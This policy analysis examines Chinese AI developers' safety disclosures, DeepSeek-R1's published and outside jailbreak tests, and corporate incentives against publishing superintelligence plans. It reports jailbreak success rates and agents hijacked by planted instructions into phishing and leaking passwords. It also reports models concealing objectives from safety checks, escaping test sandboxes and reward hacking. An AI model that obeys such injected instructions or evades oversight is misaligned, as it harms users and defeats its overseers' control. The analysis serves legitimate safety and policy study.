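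Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion hosted at Stanford, point out that when Chinese officials talk about control, they can mean politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The specialists find Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 more definite, because it contains his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but they think it is still unclear whether China's leaders are worried about alignment.

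The Index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the finding needs checking against later measures.

| Measure | Date | Binding? | What it does about loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Yes | Nothing specific; covers public services |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Yes | Nothing |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No | Suggests circuit breakers and human control |
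| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Yes, but creates no new duties for developers | Nothing specific |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Sets requirements for developers | Covers improper behavior by agents |
| Companion chatbot rules | July 2026 | Yes | Nothing |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | Flags self-improvement; adds guidance on agents |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting, September 2026 | Would be mandatory | Would cover agents |

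The agent policy comes closest. The internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued it shortly before the Index's cutoff, though the institute's summary doesn't mention it. It identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. Under the policy, users must keep the final say over decisions. These duties are useful for agents already on sale, but a requirement to improve is hard to enforce without a threshold, and the policy doesn't address a system that could outwit the people trying to block it.

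The planned standard on agent safety could provide thresholds. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first mandatory national standard of its kind in the world. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned about advanced models that break out of isolated test environments and attack real systems. If the standard requires models to pass tests for this behavior, Chinese companies will have a better case for deferring to the state, at least on agent safety.

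A general AI law looks further off. Issue 23 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, explains that the Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI gives developers no new obligations. In October 2026 the newsletter covered non-binding draft AI laws by Chinese experts and new export controls on AI. None of the measures in force specifies what a developer must do before training a system more capable than people, so the state hasn't yet done the job that the argument assigns to it.

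Open-weight models would make that job harder even with a good law. Registration gives officials power over a service inside China, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the developer's decision before release matters most for these models. Wu told his Hangzhou audience that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 other models from them. Framework 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open weights, but its only proposed remedy was that assessment of flaws spreading from such models "should be strengthened".

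### Other explanations for the reticence

Chinese companies may publish so little for reasons other than deference to the state. There are at least six other possible reasons, some of which observers have suggested. Most involve well-documented conditions whose effect on what companies publish is a guess.

| Explanation | Is the condition real? | Does it explain the silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy focused on applying AI | Yes, well documented | Probably in part |
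| Political caution | Yes, in general terms | Plausible; evidence is indirect |
| Small safety teams | Partly documented | Partly, for technical work |
| Scarce computing power | Yes, well documented | Conjecture |
| Disclosures made only in Chinese | For some documents | Unlikely to hide a whole plan |
| Wariness of US scrutiny | Yes, the scrutiny is documented | Conjecture |

The focus on applying AI has the best evidence behind it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth and pushed its adoption at home. Sheehan and Singer judged later that year that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape control but gives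 the problem medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely to happen soon. A company that follows officials' priorities would focus on products, and nobody would ask it for a superintelligence plan.

Political caution probably plays some part. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's long-term goals for AI put serious constraints on companies and scientists. A full superintelligence strategy has to cover who would control the system afterwards, and a Chinese executive has little freedom to publish an answer. Caution is a weaker explanation for the missing technical plan. The subject itself isn't taboo, since Wu spoke in public about machines surpassing people and state bodies now publish their own warnings about human survival.

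Z.ai has a small safety team that works mostly on product safety. Alibaba has one safety team for its Qwen models and another for the whole company. ByteDance set up a new safety department in 2026, according to Concordia AI. Small teams might well struggle to produce original alignment research, but they could still write down the conditions under which the company would halt.

The same objection applies to the argument that computing power is scarce. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese AI sector that is building around its limited supply of chips. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that just meeting delivery demands used up most of his team's resources. Safety experiments compete for the same chips, so scarcity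 could easily limit them, but a stopping rule doesn't need any chips.

Foreign readers miss some Chinese documents, and the institute's link to China's industry commitments leads to a Chinese-language site. But TC260 publishes its frameworks in Chinese and English, and groups such as Concordia AI follow Chinese sources closely. These groups would have good reason to publicize a superintelligence plan if they found one.

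Chinese AI developers face suspicion in the United States. *Red Lines*, a report published in June 2026, calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security". The United States put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and American officials have accused DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting China's military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny. A company in this position might expect Washington to use any report it published on its models' dangerous capabilities as evidence against it. None of the companies seems to have given this as a reason, though, and Z.ai has been open about such capabilities. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, and presented it as a help to defenders.

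### What the companies have promised

Chinese companies have already agreed to publish their approach to safety, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that doing so would be presumptuous. In December 2024, 17 of them endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the government. In July 2025, companies renewed them in slightly expanded form at the World AI Conference. Signatories promise to set up procedures for responding to security incidents, disclose how they govern safety, and explain what their models can and can't do.

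It isn't clear whether DeepSeek is still a signatory. The Future of Life Institute lists Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek as signatories of the July 2025 text, while AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. It may have signed in 2024 and not renewed. One of the Index's reviewers dismissed the commitments as "generic", which is fair, since they don't require companies to set thresholds or stop at them. But they do call for more openness than most signatories have shown.

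Z.ai made a more demanding promise when, under its old name, it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the February 2025 Paris summit, and not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep below those thresholds. Z.ai still had no published framework in the July 2026 Index. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy.

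In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published an example of such a document, a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" as early warnings, and it covers AI that deceives its overseers or copies itself. The laboratory also published results from testing models against the framework. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the laboratory's director also chairs a new standards group on AI safety. It's hard for a private company to argue that safety is beyond its role when a state-backed laboratory has written openly about it. Like the Western frameworks, the document deals with dangerous capabilities in coming models and doesn't explain how to align a superintelligence.

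### How passive the companies are

In its recommendations for each of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, the Index criticizes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety.

On the public record, the charge fits DeepSeek best. Its staff rarely speak in public, but Chen Deli, a senior researcher, did at the Wuzhen conference in November 2025. He said he was very positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society, and that technology companies should act as defenders when AI takes over most human work in the next 10 to 20 years. He was talking mainly about jobs, not about keeping AI under control. Concordia AI's October newsletter noted that DeepSeek has since given some account of how it limits reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the task. That is a real alignment problem, but handling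 it in today's agents is far from a plan for superintelligence.

Z.ai has done more by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). No published Chinese rule appears to have required the delay, so the company made a safety decision of its own. The delay came two months after the reviewers stopped collecting evidence, so they couldn't have counted it. Moonshot has also taken steps to curb the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, Concordia AI reported in October.

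Most of this activity concerns misuse by people. Concordia AI, which tests models from leading developers, found in its May 2026 update that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Even if safety is the Chinese government's job, a developer that relies on the government should be able to show how it complies, much as a nuclear operator submits a safety analysis. Framework 3.0 includes guidelines specifically for model developers. Alibaba helped draft version 2.0, so it can't easily claim not to know what officials want. It could publish a page explaining how it follows the guidance, whether it has built the suggested circuit breaker, and which employee is allowed to use it.

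## Safety tests published with DeepSeek-R1 and other Chinese open-weight models

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can test, so they could argue in their defense that the release serves the purpose of a safety report. Readers of a system card have to trust tests that the developer chose, while a researcher who downloads a model can choose her own tests, repeat other people's and examine the model's inner workings. The developer can't cut off her access if it dislikes her findings.

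Mistral, which also releases open models, made a similar argument when it came last in the July 2026 Index. It told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV.

Mistral has a point about a few of the 37 indicators. One concerns how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, extra training that changes how a model behaves. A developer can do very little about that once the weights are public. But a company that releases open models can still protect whistleblowers, say who can stop a release, answer a survey, and publish a safety framework. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework and hasn't. Max Tegmark told AFP that his institute "reached out many, many times" and that Mistral never responded to the survey. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and both got a C- for current harms, the domain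 that includes safety benchmarks. Meta got a D- there and xAI an F.

DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, is the best test of the openness argument. By September 2025, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, making it the site's most popular open-weight model to date, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Outsiders tested it heavily, and DeepSeek eventually published its own tests.

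### What DeepSeek published about R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that compared it to rivals on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The paper gave no safety scores, but it reported that R1 did worse on a Chinese factual quiz than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base, because safety training had made R1 refuse some of the questions.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, came out in Nature on 17 September. It added a short statement on ethics and safety, and its supplement has a safety report of about eleven pages. DeepSeek has since added the same statement to the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so the current preprint makes the original disclosure look better than it was.

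The safety report distinguishes between R1 itself and R1 behind the filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service. The filter checks each user's question against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3, which judges the answer against eleven standards. These range from obeying local law to not giving instructions for making weapons. The service can then withdraw the answer. DeepSeek published the full prompt it gives V3 and advised other companies that use R1 to build a similar filter.

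The researchers ran several sets of tests:

- Six public benchmarks covered dangers such as self-harm, fraud, discrimination and violence. DeepSeek took the scores for four of them from HELM, a Stanford evaluation site, and ran the other two itself.
- An in-house set had 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on 28 topics.
- For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined the in-house questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

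| Model | Average on six benchmarks (higher is safer) | HarmBench, one of the six | Unsafe answers, in-house questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no filter | 85.9 | 35.0 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with filter | 95.0 | 89.3 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 91.5 | 67.0 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.3 | 96.0 | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 95.3 | 83.0 | 13.8% | 29.7% |
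| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 92.2 | 72.7 | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 93.6 | 84.0 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 94.6 | 83.3 | 10.7% | 26.2% |

Guo and colleagues concluded that R1's inherent safety is "moderate", comparable to GPT-4o's, and that the filter raises it to a superior standard. The comparison with GPT-4o is fair for plain questions, where 25.2% of R1's answers and 22.0% of GPT-4o's were unsafe, but not for jailbreaks. When jailbroken without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

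The filter works mostly by refusing questions. R1 refused 87.3% of the jailbreak questions with the filter and 1.9% without it. Refusing is a reasonable way to run a public service, but people who download R1 get the model without the filter.

DeepSeek said that open models suffer more from jailbreaks because locally run copies lack a safety filter. Its own results don't support this very well. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers about as often as GPT-4o. R1 did much worse than other open models, so the weakness has more to do with R1 than with open release.

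DeepSeek's researchers attributed R1's poor score on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to copyright, because R1 would supply song lyrics when it should have refused. This explanation is also doubtful. HarmBench has 400 text prompts, of which 100 ask for copyrighted material. If DeepSeek used all 400, failing every copyright prompt would have lowered R1's score by 25 points, but it lost 65, so it must also have failed more than half of the other prompts. When the scoring left out R1's visible reasoning, its score rose from 35 to 58, and copyright could then explain more than half of the loss. The increase also means that R1's reasoning often contained harmful material that its final answer left out, and anyone who runs the model can read that reasoning.

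The researchers also wrote that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behavior "exceptionally well". This can only be true of the filtered service, because without the filter 28.9% of R1's answers in that category were unsafe, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

In a further test, DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. A model that refused every question would score 80%, more than GPT-4o (75.2%) or R1 without the filter (74.2%). R1 with the filter scored 85.9%.

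China's 2024 test for public chatbots requires at least 90% of answers to be acceptable. On DeepSeek's own questions, which aren't the official ones, R1 would pass only with the service's filter. The rule applies to the service, so a developer can comply and still release a model that would fail on its own.

DeepSeek's safety comparison can't have influenced its decision to release R1 in January, because it includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later, and HELM scores that DeepSeek collected in April. DeepSeek may have run safety tests before the release, but Guo and colleagues don't describe a test that the model had to pass.

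Peer review at *Nature* helped draw out information that nobody had forced DeepSeek to publish. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek added details about R1's safety and training data in response to reviewers' comments, and that R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works for Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that unless companies share much of this information publicly, it becomes "very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not". However, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* describes a published commentary that criticizes the study for limited safety evaluations and for saying too little about its training data.

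None of the 28 topics concerned whether R1 deceives its users for reasons of its own, resists correction or could act without supervision. The questions about cybercrime and dangerous substances tested whether R1 would refuse to help, not how much help it could give.

### Outside tests of R1 and its successors

Outsiders found R1's main weakness long before DeepSeek published it. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 prompts chosen at random from HarmBench, and R1 gave a harmful answer to all 50. Dyos (2025) reported the result in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* on 2 February, less than two weeks after R1's release. The assessment cost less than $50. This is strong evidence for part of the openness argument, since outsiders needed neither DeepSeek's permission nor much money to find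 the weakness.

R1 failed on all 50 of Cisco's prompts, but with so few prompts its true failure rate could have been as low as about 94%. In Cisco's chart, Meta's Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o also failed on most of the prompts (96% and 86%), while OpenAI's o1-preview failed on only 26%. Cisco also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI Defense, a product that protects AI systems, and its post recommends that companies buy protection from third parties.

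Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods may have weakened R1's safeguards. There is some evidence for this. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, found signs that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek's own figures also show this. The study also found that R1 could produce jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models, so its weaknesses also affected people who didn't use it. Training a model to reason doesn't have to make it less safe, though. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, resisted jailbreaks better than any other unfiltered or commercial model that DeepSeek tested, apart from DeepSeek's own filtered services, so DeepSeek probably put less effort into safety training.

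In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model, an updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that AI agents running on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords.

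CAISI has an interest in the outcome. It studies adversaries' AI under instructions from a White House plan, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Its announcement also gives only one combined figure for the four American models, which include OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. A separate figure for gpt-oss would have shown whether an open-weight model can resist the same attack.

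| Tester | Interest in the result | Model | Size of the test | Unsafe answers under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | Cisco sells AI security | R1 | 50 prompts | 100% |
| CAISI | US government agency charged with assessing rivals | R1, updated version | Not in its announcement | 94% |
| DeepSeek | Developer | R1, no filter | 1,120 questions, 2,232 templates | 85.9% |

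A security vendor, a rival government and DeepSeek itself all found that R1's safeguards fail against most jailbreaks, though their percentages aren't strictly comparable because they used different prompts and attacks. DeepSeek's figure is the most convincing of the three because the company had an incentive to report a lower one.

The argument that public scrutiny makes open models safer depends on developers fixing the flaws that outsiders publicize. *Security Stress Test*, a 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the research group FAR.AI, found that a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on the new one without any changes. This kind of flaw is hard to fix, and DeepSeek may have tried.

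### Safety reporting in 2026

CAISI has continued to test Chinese models, but its later tests focus more on what the models can do than on how well they resist misuse. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, covers hacking, programming, science, mathematics and censorship, but does not test the model's safeguards. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking solved about half of the tasks on one hacking benchmark and 40% on another, compared with 66% and 74% for GPT-5.

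In April 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The agency also checked Z.ai's claim that its GLM-5.2 model ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. Companies are likely to overstate their safety results too, which is a reason for outsiders to check them.

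Outside checks also have limits. CAISI based its preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. If a model solves half of them, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points in either direction, which is enough to confuse a moderately dangerous model with a very dangerous one.

The developers' own reporting in 2026 covers more than DeepSeek did with R1, though unevenly:

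| Developer | Disclosed by the developer | Found by outsiders | Main risk area |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | How it limits reward hacking | Old jailbreak still works on V4 Pro | Harmful content; misalignment, in part |
| Alibaba | How prone its models are to misalignment | Better benchmark results than expected | Misalignment, including deception |
| Z.ai | A test for deceptive alignment and autonomy; GLM-5.3's hacking skills | GLM-5.2 weaker at coding than claimed | Deception, loss of control, cyberattacks |
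| Moonshot | Steps against use of Kimi in cyberattacks | Hacking ability of Kimi K3 | Cyberattacks |

The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with being more transparent than its peers about "misalignment propensity", meaning how readily a model acts against what its developers or users want. Propensity tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, whereas most tests in this area measure what it can do, such as write a computer virus. Propensity is closer to the question of whether people could control a more powerful system. Alibaba still got an F for risk assessment.

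DeepSeek and Z.ai also got an F in that domain, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities and "human uplift trials". These trials measure whether people do better at a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, with a model's help than without it. The grades suggest that these three companies had published very little testing of this kind by June 2026. The Index doesn't grade Moonshot or MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models.

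Concordia AI fills part of the gap by repeating its own tests of leading models over time. In May 2026 it found that safety against loss of control had stagnated. No single company would publish such a finding about its competitors. The result is unsurprising, since most of the developers' own reports deal with harmful answers and hacking rather than loss of control.

### Limits of testing a released model

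Outsiders can only test an open-weight model after the developer has released it. Less than two weeks after R1's release, Cisco found that the model's safeguards worked badly, but by then DeepSeek could no longer take the weights back. When a closed model fails, its developer can at least add a filter for every user or switch the model off.

Testing the downloaded weights also provides little evidence about versions that other people have modified. In their safety statement, Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning could undo R1's built-in protections. The outside results therefore show how well R1's safeguards work when nobody has tampered with them, but people who want to misuse the model have good reason to tamper. The model's capabilities can also grow after release, as people train it further or give it better tools.

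The best argument for openly releasing today's Chinese models is that they trail the frontier. If DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind, stronger closed models have existed for that long, and defenders have had time to prepare for what it can do. The argument wouldn't apply to the first superintelligence, because nobody would have had eight months of experience with anything similar. It also works only while open developers stay behind, and these companies are trying to catch up.

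Developers could keep most of the benefits of openness and lose less of the protection by releasing in stages. A company could give outside testers the weights a month before everyone else and publish what they found. Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights shows that a commercial open-weight developer can wait. A month might be too short to find subtle flaws, but outsiders found R1's flaws in far less time.

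Even with staged release, the public would learn nothing about the models a company keeps to itself. Researchers who download V4 Pro can't see what DeepSeek is training now, whether it uses a stronger model to help build the next one, or which results its staff found alarming. They can measure how often a model gives unsafe answers, but not what rate the company would consider too high. DeepSeek published a failure rate of 85.9% for R1 under jailbreaks and kept the weights available, and it has never said what rate would have led it to withhold them.

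## Why companies have little incentive to publish a plan

DeepSeek had little to gain by naming a failure rate at which it would withhold R1, and it would have embarrassed itself the first time a model exceeded the limit. Developers face the same choice about superintelligence on a larger scale. The public would get most of the benefit of a published plan, because outsiders could find its mistakes and hold the company to it, while the company would bear most of the drawbacks. In the disclosure-cost model, a company rationally stays silent once those drawbacks are large enough compared with the reward. There is good evidence for some of the drawbacks, but others are mostly guesses about what executives think.

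### What publishing can cost

A company's lawyers may well be the first to object to publishing a plan. US law bans deceptive business practices, so a company that breaks a public promise can face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a risk it avoids by promising nothing. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook (now Meta) of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the settlement. Public commitments can also be used in private lawsuits, as when Elon Musk quoted OpenAI's founding commitments in his 2024 suit against the company.

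Investors can also sue over misleading statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't break the main federal rule against misleading investors, but a half-truth, which misleads by leaving something out, can. A company that publishes part of a plan may therefore run more legal risk than one that publishes nothing. Careful wording reduces the risk, which may be why xAI and Google DeepMind replaced "would" with "may" in their frameworks, though they could also have simply wanted more freedom.

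*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering, told investors that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. This is the best direct evidence that companies have an incentive not to publish, because Anthropic can be sued over false statements in a prospectus.

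Companies that disclose more also give critics more to comment on. When OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety standards, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called the decision "a welcome sign". Gina Neff of Cambridge said it showed how much more OpenAI had to do, the Kenyan broadcaster KBC reported. The Index doesn't grade SSI, so SSI drew no such comment there. But a company can avoid criticism by staying silent only if the graders leave it out. The Index does grade xAI and Mistral, and both got an F for existential safety and bad press afterward.

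A published plan with stopping rules could also require a company to stop while its rivals continued. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, a rule that halted self-improvement at a dangerous point would interrupt the business Anthropic has presented to investors.

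Pausing training would also be expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two months of those bills come to about $11.6 billion. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause, so it wouldn't lose all that money. But Zvi thinks its growth slowed in the third quarter partly because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, which suggests that a company with an ageing model loses ground quickly.

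Investors don't seem to demand a plan. They valued SSI at about $32 billion when it had no product. SpaceX, which already owned xAI, raised $75 billion in its June 2026 listing, six months after xAI received an F for existential safety. The SpaceX listing is weaker evidence than SSI's valuation, because SpaceX's shareholders were also buying into a rocket and satellite business.

Shareholders have little reason to pay for protection against extinction. Zvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor who fears that outcome can't profit by choosing the company most likely to prevent it, because nobody would be left to collect. Investors do care about smaller failures. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research said the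 more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" means for Anthropic's ability to grow.

Writing a technical plan takes safety researchers, and xAI reported only four safety staff in 2025. The shortage is partly a result of weak incentives, since a company with no interest in a plan won't hire people to write one. An honest plan would also have to admit that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. A plaintiff could later use that admission to show that the company knew of the danger, and a government could ask why the work was continuing.

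### Which reasons companies have given

Developers have said very little about why they don't publish a plan, so most of the account above is inference.

| Possible reason for silence | What companies have said | What observers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Nothing about plans; xAI argues in court that a state disclosure law violates its freedom of speech | Lawyers prefer no promise to a broken one |
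| Scrutiny and criticism | Anthropic says regulators have used its disclosures against it | Silent companies hope to escape notice |
| The race | Anthropic and OpenAI say a rival's progress or conduct can loosen their own commitments | Other companies avoid stopping rules for the same reason |
| Investors' indifference | Nothing | Companies see no financial reward for a plan |
| Few safety staff | xAI gave its numbers but didn't offer them as a reason | Some companies have nobody to write a plan |
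| An unsolved problem | Z.ai says the field is moving fast and many uncertainties remain | Other companies don't want to admit it |

Z.ai is the only company to have explained why it is withholding a strategy that it says exists. SSI has defended keeping research ideas private but hasn't explained why it has no published stopping rule. Anthropic complained about scrutiny but disclosed anyway, so its complaint shows that disclosure has a real drawback, not that the drawback is large enough to stop any company from disclosing.

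### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Silence is much riskier for a company selling shares to the public, because US securities rules require it to describe the material risks of the investment, and investors can sue if it leaves out a material fact that the rules require. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages are risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks, so the length alone doesn't prove much.

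Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An earlier draft said that models' awareness of tests puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic also told investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

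Lawyers still shaped how much Anthropic admitted. On existential risk, the company wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company. Zvi criticizes this passive wording for playing down the danger. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

The rules require companies to disclose risks, and a warning is much easier to write than a plan. To turn any of the warnings below into part of a plan, a company would have to make a further decision.

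| Warning to investors | What a plan would have to specify |
|---|---|
| Alignment may become harder to measure | How unreliable the measurements could get before work stopped |
| Claude increasingly does Anthropic's research, including safety research | Which results people must check themselves |
| Models may develop too fast to evaluate | A minimum testing period, and who could extend it |
| Safety work competes with computing and salaries for limited funds | A minimum budget for safety |
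| Other developers may not adopt similar safeguards | What Anthropic would do if they didn't |

Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but gave investors no budget figure. It had already said elsewhere that safety took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July. Anthropic addresses the last row in its published framework, where it says it would delay alone only if it believed it had a significant lead.

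Under securities law, a company may also have to disclose a safety commitment in its prospectus as a risk, because a promise that protects the public may cost shareholders money. Anthropic listed its support for regulation among its risk factors, since the rules it favors could limit its products or slow its growth. A company with a strict stopping rule would probably have to describe it to investors as a threat to revenue.

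Anthropic's offering suggests that fear of how investors will react is a poor excuse for hiding bad news. The company sold its shares at $83, above the range it had set eight days earlier, and raised $81.3 billion. That price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may issue, compared with the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. Nobody can say how much of the gap came from the warnings in its prospectus and how much from slower growth. Investors expect warnings in every prospectus, so the same admissions might frighten them more if a company volunteered them in a safety plan.

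Regulators could ask companies for more than warnings. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring listed companies to describe each year how they assess and manage cybersecurity risks. The SEC has no equivalent rule for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

### What a company can gain by publishing

The reward Anthropic mentions most is winning business customers. Amodei has argued that companies want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. But these customers mainly want today's products to work, and they can learn more about that from a system card than from a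 superintelligence strategy. The largest customers, two of which brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, can also ask for safety information privately instead of waiting for a public document.

Insurers could be a stronger influence. They could offer cheaper cover to labs with credible plans, as fire insurers have long done for buildings with sprinklers. But the market for insuring AI catastrophes barely exists, so insurers have little chance to offer such discounts. Anthropic told investors that possibly no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, has the capacity or expertise to cover such an event.

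Researchers who care about safety are few and can choose their employer. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, weeks after leaving OpenAI and complaining that safety there had taken a back seat to "shiny products". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. These moves support the idea that a reputation for safety attracts staff, but not that a published strategy does, because Anthropic had no superintelligence strategy either.

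Publishing a plan can win over regulators or antagonize them. Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Donald Trump has called the company an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". In February 2026 he ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company disabled them for all customers until the department relented (Mint, *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*).

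Neither dispute began with a published safety plan. The first concerned terms of use, and in the second the Commerce Department cited national security. OpenAI, which has a different relationship with the White House, faced similar restrictions on a later model, so officials may have been reacting to what the models could do. Still, an executive at a company that says less publicly could conclude from Anthropic's year that officials in Washington do not reward candor.

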